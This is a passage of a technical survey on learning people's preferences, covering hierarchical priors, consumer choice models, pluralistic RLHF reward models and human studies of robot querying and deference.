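Birlutiu and colleagues replayed recorded choices in this study, as they did in a shorter version, *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, so nobody adjusted a hearing aid during the experiment. They also separated the two groups of listeners by hand, but suggested that a future version could find such groups automatically, as a Dirichlet process would. In a doctoral thesis, Nielsen worked on an interactive system that users could teach directly. Nielsen noted that people otherwise tune such devices by trial and error or by describing what they hear to a professional, often ambiguously.

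### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the older methods when a few numbers can describe each option. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) calls information gain the state of the art for choosing questions in such cases. Neural networks have too many parameters for the usual calculation, so Zhou and Biyik track uncertainty in a small subspace of the parameters. They tested this on standard control benchmarks. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) keeps Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process but adds a prior on $\beta$, so the system infers both what a person likes and how consistently they choose. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), $\beta$ varies by question, depending on which features the robot assumes the person will attend to.

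The largest of the recent experiments had 960 online participants. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) split them evenly between two methods of learning from a few comparisons, two kinds of content, and two sets of instructions, with 120 people per combination. The new method had an advantage with people, as it had in simulations. But half the participants played a character from a short description, so their choices show how well the method learns an assigned taste.

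*CRED* (2026) tested how a robot should design its questions, with six per task. Participants found CRED's questions easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding. This matters for the choice model because people probably answer hard questions less reliably. The instructions again determined the right answer, for example by telling people that driving over grass might waste energy.

Other studies have people help the robot find its missing features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections, such as ones to keep a robot's coffee away from electronics. The new method learned the preference and kept performing well, while competing methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) used a real robot arm to test whether people give more useful demonstrations when the robot names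 the features it has misunderstood. This robot asks for help with a specific gap in its understanding, whereas Bobu and colleagues' robot could only ignore a push it couldn't explain.

Later work also starts from earlier people, as Birlutiu and colleagues did. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) represents each new user as a mixture of previous ones and uses a few comparisons to set the weights. In one of their comparison methods, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted a population mean and covariance to earlier users, and again used the single best estimate for every new user.

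### Small samples and deference

A small sample can be enough to show that a prior rules out what people want. One golfer with a favourite target in the middle shows that the linear prior can fail. Because each participant tried every method, differences between people also didn't obscure the comparison. But a hyperprior needs information about how common a preference is, and a small sample gives a poor estimate of that. If 5% of people have some unusual preference, a study with 12 participants has a 54% chance of including none of them. The study would need 59 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If none of the 12 has the preference, up to 22% of the population could still have it, at the 95% confidence level.

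Researchers often tell participants which preference to teach, because they can then measure how far what the robot learned is from that preference. Bobu and colleagues did this so that differences in taste wouldn't affect the scores. Assigning preferences also removes the variation between people that a hierarchical prior is supposed to learn.

A preset reward function may not match how people judge. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short clips of a robot. In some comparisons, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower "true" reward because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect.

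Few of these experiments measure deference, mainly because their designs don't let the robot choose between asking and acting. The golf robot always asked its 15 questions, and the robot in *CRED* always asked six. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) observes that earlier work focused on the accuracy of what the robot learned rather than on how people experienced teaching it. A test of deference would also need mistakes that participants care about, and these are hard to arrange safely. In the study with typed corrections, participants watched a simulation because some methods made the real arm move erratically.

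Bobu and colleagues' $\hat\beta$ is a natural choice for such a test, but it could easily have the wrong effect, because a low value can mean either that the person is careless or that the robot is missing a feature. The distinction hardly matters for learning, since the robot should learn less in both cases, but it is crucial for deference. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to wait for a user it thinks is unreliable, so a robot that used $\hat\beta$ in that calculation would defer least when its understanding of the user was poorest.

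## Preference data from consumers and language model users

Estimating how common a preference is takes far more people than most experiments include. Two kinds of record are large enough to help: scanner panels, which log what the same households buy over time, and the many thousands of comparisons between chatbot answers that AI developers have collected. The shoppers were spending their own money, though on simple products with a few obvious features. Chatbot answers vary in far more ways, but developers usually pool the comparisons without recording who made them.

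### Hierarchical models of shoppers

Greg Allenby, Peter Rossi and other marketing researchers built hierarchical priors for purchase data. Their basic model combines the softmax formula with a normal population distribution. If $x_j$ lists the features of product $j$, such as its brand and price, and $b_i$ holds household $i$'s weights on those features, then

$$P(i \text{ buys } j) = \frac{e^{x_j\cdot b_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k\cdot b_i}}, \qquad b_i \sim N(\mu, \Sigma),$$

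with a hyperprior on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. The full method samples $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and every household's weights together, so it keeps the uncertainty about the population that Birlutiu and colleagues' single best estimates left out.

In the course notes *Discrete Choice and Bayesian Methods*, the randomness in this formula represents everything that affects the shopper's decision but that the analyst doesn't observe. On this interpretation, a household that seems to choose erratically may have good reasons that are missing from the data, so an assistant shouldn't conclude that the household is careless.

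The normal distribution is convenient, but using it is a strong assumption about the shape of the distribution of preferences. In an invented detergent market, 95% of households have a price sensitivity of about 1, meaning that each extra dollar on the price lowers a product's reward by about 1. When one of two otherwise equal brands costs a dollar less, these households pick it 73% of the time. The other 5% are bargain hunters with a price sensitivity of about 5, who pick the cheaper brand 99% of the time. The standard deviation of price sensitivity within each group is 0.3.

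The single normal distribution that best fits this market has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.92. It implies that 10% of households would rather pay more. It also implies that only about 1 in 6,000 households has a sensitivity above 4.5, although nearly 5% do. Before a new household's first purchase, an assistant with this prior has almost no reason to ask whether the household hunts for bargains.

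Enough purchases would still reveal any household's sensitivity, because the normal prior doesn't rule out any value. But the assistant learns slowly about unusual people. Suppose a bargain hunter's purchases so far give an estimated sensitivity of 5, with a standard error of 1. The normal prior pulls the estimate down to 2.9, whereas a prior that represents the two groups separately leaves it at almost 5.

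### What mixed logit models can represent

Averaging the softmax formula over a population with distribution $f$ gives what economists call the mixed logit model:

$$P(\text{choose } j) = \int \frac{e^{x_j\cdot b}}{\sum_k e^{x_k\cdot b}}\, f(b)\, db.$$

A hierarchical model can describe patterns that a single softmax formula can't. Suppose half of all shoppers insist on powder detergent and half on liquid, and a shop that stocks one of each adds a second, identical liquid. The powder keeps its 50% share, and the two liquids split the rest. A single softmax formula, fitted to the original even split, would predict a third for each.

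McFadden and Train proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. In a random utility model, people pick the option with the highest utility for them, and utilities can vary across people in any way. The theorem holds because one can draw a utility function from the true population, multiply it by a large number and apply the softmax formula to get choice probabilities. The larger the number, the closer the probability of the best option gets to 1. Averaged over many draws, these probabilities approach the true share of people who choose each option.

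The theorem holds only if the designer can freely choose both the features and the distribution $f$, so it doesn't cover a designer who insists that $f$ is normal. It also guarantees only a match to the shares of choices, and the distribution that matches them may not be the true distribution of tastes. In the construction above, for instance, multiplying by a large number causes all the noise in people's choices to be counted as taste. Athey and Imbens (2007), in *Discrete Choice Models with Multiple Unobserved Choice Characteristics*, ask how much a model must leave unobserved before it can explain arbitrary patterns of choice. They allow for unrecorded tastes and unrecorded characteristics of products. The latter are like features that matter to a user but are missing from a robot's model.

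### The shape of tastes in purchase records

According to the statistician Dey, researchers typically assume that tastes are normally distributed. Dey instead used a Dirichlet process prior that changes with the consumer's characteristics, and fitted it to households' peanut butter purchases and to a supermarket chain's data on 31 brands of breakfast cereal.

*Assessing Heterogeneity in Discrete Choice Models Using a Dirichlet Process Prior* (Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg, 2004) compared a Dirichlet process prior with a finite mixture of normal distributions, then the dominant method. The mixture allows people within one component to differ, but researchers have to fit it separately for each number of components and then choose among the fits, whereas a Dirichlet process needs only one.

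Kim and colleagues needed a large number of components to adequately represent the distribution of tastes in households' purchases of liquid detergent, but they could then reduce these to far fewer segments that a marketing manager might care about. One bell curve described these shoppers poorly, but that doesn't mean they came in many distinct kinds, because a smooth, lopsided distribution with no types at all also takes several bell curves to approximate. This fits the earlier theorems, in which the number of components grows to make up for errors in the assumed shape. It also suggests that a designer should judge a mixture by its predictions and use as many components as good predictions require.

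A person's tastes may also vary from one occasion to the next. Becker, Danaf and colleagues (2018) note that mixed logit models mostly account for differences between individuals, although preferences may vary in other ways. A designer could add a level to the hierarchy that lets the weights for each occasion vary around the person's average. Without that level, the model has to treat a shopper who buys cheap detergent for the garage and expensive detergent for baby clothes as someone who chooses at random.

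Purchase data contradict a further assumption, that successive choices are independent. In *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009) studied why people tend to buy the brand they bought last time. Differences in taste alone can produce this pattern. If half the population picks brand A 80% of the time and the other half picks brand B 80% of the time, 68% of purchases will repeat the previous one, even though nobody has a habit. A researcher who assumes the wrong distribution of tastes could therefore mistake these differences for habit. Dubé and colleagues used a flexible distribution to guard against this, and still found inertia in purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice.

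Habit makes repeated choices weaker evidence of preference. A shopper who has no preference between two brands, but repeats the last purchase 80% of the time, will buy the same brand five times in a row with probability 0.41, compared with 0.06 if the choices were independent. If an assistant picks the first brand and the user keeps buying it out of habit, the assistant could wrongly infer that the user prefers it.

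### One reward model for many annotators

Language model developers have generally made much simpler assumptions about the population. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses the softmax formula to fit one reward model to all the comparisons, as though everyone shared the same reward function. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly.

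Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this method learns when people differ. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which people choose answer $a$ over answer $b$, and let $\hat u(a)$ be the fitted score. If every pair is equally common in the data, the scores that fit best satisfy

$$\sum_b p(a,b) = \sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b))}}$$

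for every answer $a$. The left side, divided by the number of answers, is the average share of people who prefer $a$ to another answer. The right side increases with $\hat u(a)$, so the model ranks answers by how often they win. In voting theory, this rule is the Borda count.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But users prefer the response without it in 80% of comparisons, so the fitted reward model scores mentioning the grant 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

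Equivalently, each person's opinion of an answer counts as the answer's percentile in that person's ranking of all answers, regardless of how strongly the person feels. Extreme preferences therefore get less weight than they would under averaging, which hurts the students who need the grant but also limits the influence of a fanatical minority. Annotators also have a reason to misreport. Someone who likes A best and fears that B will win can rank B last, even if they think C is worse.

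Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted model ranks answers correctly by average utility if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example violates the same-distribution condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about most other content. As explained earlier, no method can in general recover average utility from comparisons when it is unknown who made them.

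A developer who knows each group's preferences but wants a single model must still decide how to combine them. Shirali and colleagues proved that a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus a constant, is the only combination that always leads to a well-defined best policy. Other rules can depend on quantities that can't be inferred from choices. Suppose answer A has a reward of 4 for one group and 1 for another, and answer B has a reward of 2 for both. A rule that maximises the worst-off group's reward selects B. Adding 5 to both of the second group's rewards changes none of its choices, but the rule then selects A. The sum of the rewards is higher for A in both cases. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as a mixture of reward models with an egalitarian objective. MaxMin-RLHF therefore needs a further assumption about where each group's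 reward scale begins.

### Giving each answer a range of scores

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) groups the remedies for averaging people's preferences by how finely they divide people. Some keep a single reward model but let it represent more disagreement, some fit a reward model to each group of annotators, and some fit one to each person. The last approach risks creating "echo chambers".

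Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy keeps one model but gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, answer $a$ has a mean $\mu(a)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(a)$, and

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(a)+\sigma^2(b)}}\right).$$

The variance represents disagreement and anything else that affected the choice but is missing from the data. More comparisons don't shrink it to zero.

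Researchers tested the method on a dataset in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and honesty, and half on harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. This drop let the method detect the mix of two standards.

The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of the test cases. A version with distributions did worse, at 32%, when it compared average scores, but the rate fell to 13% when it compared the lowest plausible scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was then two points below the ordinary model's. As with the cautious robot that avoided lava, much of the benefit came from the rule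 for acting on the uncertainty.

This method treats the scores of different answers as independent draws, so it isn't a hierarchical prior over people. If half the users love long answers, the model gives every long answer a wide range of scores. After one user has picked the long answer ten times, the model still predicts a 50% chance that they will pick it the eleventh time.

### A latent variable for each user

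Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, linked each person's choices through a hidden list of numbers, $z$. One neural network guesses $z$ from a few of the user's past comparisons, and another calculates the reward $r(s,z)$ of an answer $s$ for that user. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[\log P(\text{choices} \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

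where $q(z)$ is the first network's normal approximation to the posterior, $p(z)$ is a fixed prior, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second keeps the system from reading too much into a few choices.

In the hierarchy, the second network turns the fixed distribution of $z$ into a distribution of reward functions across the population. Training selects a single best network, so this is large-scale empirical Bayes. The distribution's support is the set of reward functions the network can produce as $z$ varies, which can include both separate types and smooth variation.

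The language model tests used GPT-2 and Llama 2, both since superseded. In one dataset, two simulated users agreed about the best and worst of four pets but ranked the middle two differently. In the others, each "user" always preferred the answer with the higher rating on one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. The GPT-2 results, as the percentage of comparisons predicted correctly, were:

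| Data | One reward model | Latent variable per user |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | 94.9 | 100 |
| Two attributes | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Four attributes | 53.5 | 61.5 |

The baseline in the second row is low because Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which all users agreed. When two users disagree about every remaining pair, a model that ignores who is choosing must be right for one and wrong for the other, so it scores about 50%. If real users disagreed about a fifth of comparisons, a 25-point gain in accuracy on those comparisons would raise overall accuracy by 5 points.

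Comparisons don't determine the scale of each user's rewards, so Poddar and colleagues replaced each raw reward with the probability that the user would prefer that option to others in the data. This puts all users' rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and amounts to a separate Borda count for each user. It made training more reliable, but the designer still chooses the scale.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) criticizes the method for needing a fixed number of comparisons from each new user, and reports that it collapses in control tasks with many possible states or long sequences of actions. The paper adds that a reward model can predict held-out choices accurately and still produce a system that behaves badly.

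### Mixtures that depend on the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, used a finite mixture of $K$ reward functions. The weight on each function depends on the prompt $x$:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid x)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_k(x,a)-r_k(x,b))}}.$$

This model assigns a type to each comparison rather than to each person, so the same user can be one type when asking for a poem and another when asking for medical advice.

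Shen and colleagues proved that a single reward model has a minimum error that grows with the differences between groups. A mixture model, which represents the groups separately, reduces this error only when there is information about which group a user is in. For example, if half of users pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time, the best prediction for an unknown user is a 50% chance of picking A, with or without a mixture.

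A second stage of training supplies this information. Each training example comes with a stated context, such as a request for scientific rigour. The method changes the weight $\omega_k$ on each reward function to

$$\omega_k' \propto \omega_k\, P(\text{choice} \mid r_k)^{1/\tau},$$

which is Bayes' rule when $\tau = 1$. It then trains a small network, the router, to predict these updated weights from the prompt and context alone. Fifty examples per criterion were enough for most of the gain.

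On HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings on five attributes, accuracy rose from 0.763 with a single reward model to 0.783. The gain looked much bigger on RPR, which has nine criteria such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy, but it depended on the training data:

| Training data, tested on RPR | Single reward model | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR (5,800 pairs) | 0.659 | 0.784 | 0.822 |
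| HelpSteer2 (23,500 pairs) | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.813 |
| preference-700K | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.811 |

With the largest dataset, the advantage shrank from 16 points to one, so most of the original gap seems to come from a poor baseline, trained on a small set of contradictory labels, rather than from a limit on what one reward model can do.

Direct evidence about preferences worked better than a description of them. When Shen and colleagues set the weights using 16 labelled comparisons per criterion, taken from the test data, accuracy on RPR reached 0.897. This agrees with Arcanjo and colleagues' finding that details about a person added little to a prior. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) builds a finite mixture into the language model, without a separate reward model. Its three sets of preferences came from formulas for sentiment, informativeness and grammar.

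### Inferring a new person's reward from examples

A mixture can combine only the reward functions it has already learned. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) instead trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict a new person's next choice from a few of their earlier ones. The network learns its prior implicitly from the people in its training data.

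They argue that choices alone are not enough for this. In their simplified network, everything known about a person comes from the average

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tanh\left(\tfrac12\,\phi\cdot\theta\right)\phi\right],$$

where $\theta$ is the person's feature weights and $\phi$ is the difference in features between two options. The network then has to recover $\theta$ by multiplying this average by a fixed matrix, but the tanh function flattens out as preferences get stronger. With one feature that always differs by 1, a multiplier that is right for weak preferences turns a true weight of 1 into 0.92 and a true weight of 4 into 1.93. The network would expect the second person to choose the better option 87% of the time instead of 98%.

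Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", even with expressive networks. Their theorem doesn't support such a broad claim, because the obstacle they found is in the linear network rather than in the data. If the feature differences vary in every direction, $\mu(\theta)$ is the gradient of a strictly convex function, so different values of $\theta$ give different averages. A network that could invert $\mu$ would therefore recover $\theta$ from enough noisy choices.

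Their remedy, response time, could still be valuable for another reason. It might separate caring more from choosing more carefully, which choices alone can't do, provided that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. They assume that a person gathers noisy evidence at a rate equal to the reward gap $g$ and decides when it reaches a threshold $a$. The person then picks the better option with probability $\tfrac12(1+\tanh(ag))$ after an average time of $(a/g)\tanh(ag)$. A careful person with $a = 1$ and $g = 1$ and a hastier person who cares more, with $a = 0.5$ and $g = 2$, both pick the better option 88% of the time, but the careful person takes four times as long.

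Sun and colleagues tested the method on 42 people who had each made between 60 and 200 choices between pairs of foods. They held out a few people as a new type. With 16 example choices, response times raised accuracy for this group from 0.631 to 0.705. The network's inputs included each participant's own rating of every food, so it only had to infer how participants combined their ratings when they weren't sure which food they would get.

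### Where the classical priors are missing

None of these systems uses a Dirichlet process or Gaussian process prior over people, and published reward models for language models that use one seem to be very rare or nonexistent. *VRM* (2026) has a Dirichlet prior, but it is over the weights given to objectives such as safety when judging an answer. Like Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's, it is a prior on a single reward function.

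The number of weights is a likely reason. A shopper's weights may cover a dozen product features, but the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA produces 4,096 features for each answer, according to Liu and colleagues. A normal population distribution over that many weights has a covariance matrix with 8.4 million separate entries, far too many to estimate from any set of annotators. The systems above avoid this by describing each person with a short list of numbers. One model that Liu and colleagues review does the same with a low-rank matrix, which links information about the annotator to the features of the answer. A designer could still put a Dirichlet process on the short list.

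### Uncertainty about the reward model itself

A reward model can be uncertain because people differ or because it has seen too little data, and many papers on "Bayesian" reward models address only the second. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, score an answer as

$$r = \theta \cdot \Phi,$$

where $\theta$ measures how strongly the answer shows each of many factors and $\Phi$ gives the value of each factor. Both have Gamma priors, which rule out negative values, and the method pushes most entries towards zero. The aim is to stop the model from relying on accidental patterns, such as a link between length and quality.

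With 40,000 training comparisons, accuracy on new ones rose from 68.8% to 74.2%. On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Duan and colleagues report that two language models trained with their method gained an average of 12.2 and 6.6 points across eight benchmarks, but the individual scores they list imply gains of only 7.5 and 0.2.

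The values in $\Phi$ are the same for everybody, and with enough data the uncertainty about them disappears, even if half the users want long answers and half want short ones. If a developer trains five reward models on comparisons from such a population, all five will rate long and short answers equally. Their agreement will look like confidence, although every user has a firm preference, and only the current user can settle which length they want. On an unfamiliar topic, the five models may give different scores to an answer that every user would like, and more data from anyone would settle the difference.

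Some methods don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) gives each answer a normal distribution of rewards, whose variance grows when the model's predictions turn out wrong. Disagreement between annotators also makes predictions wrong, so an assistant can't tell from a large variance whether its user could resolve the uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to what an assistant needs because it infers a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations of the desired behavior.

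### Whether uncertainty leads to a question

MiCRo and the network built by Sun and colleagues only predict preferences. Duan and colleagues use uncertainty to make training more robust, and Siththaranjan and colleagues use it to avoid risky answers.

Two systems use uncertainty about a user's preferences to choose questions. Poddar and colleagues select the comparisons whose answers should reveal most about $z$. In simulated control tasks, this reached the same performance with half as many questions, and they suggest it could carry over to language models. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared reward functions. In each round, its method shows the user the pair of answers for which its prediction could be most wrong, given the information so far about the weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization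 via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also tracks uncertainty in a model of this kind.

In both systems that choose questions, the designer sets the number of questions in advance. Neither system weighs the value of an answer against the burden of asking, so neither can decide to defer in the sense of the off-switch game. Much of the research that Liu and colleagues review on choosing informative comparisons aims instead to get the most out of annotators before the system has any users. The *Reflective Verbal Reward Design* system does hold a conversation with its users, because people may not know what they prefer in an unfamiliar situation until they have thought about it.

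A system that never asks users what they prefer has to learn it from their reactions to the answers it would have given anyway. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when differences between users help such a "greedy" learner find the best answer for each user.

### How much simulated users can show

Most of the gains above come from simulated users. A simulated user who always prefers the more honest answer follows that rule on every topic and never changes it. A population of two or four such users consists of exact types, which is what a finite mixture assumes and what a latent variable can easily learn. The detergent buyers' tastes, by contrast, took many components to describe. Tests on simulated users therefore show that a method can separate people who are easy to separate, but not how many types a real population needs, how common the rare ones are, or how often an assistant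 would wrongly treat a new user as a familiar type.

A better source of data is PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of answers from many language models, which Liu and colleagues use for their running example. They point out that the differences between users in PRISM are part of what researchers want to learn. They also note that a researcher must first decide whether to estimate the average preference, a group's, an individual's, or a compromise acceptable to many.

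In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used real annotators' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They sorted 21 annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each. One model for everyone predicted 52.1% of held-out choices, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of their own groups' choices. This gain of about one point is far smaller than most of the gains with simulated users. But all three models were barely better than guessing, so the experiment doesn't show whether grouping real people helps.
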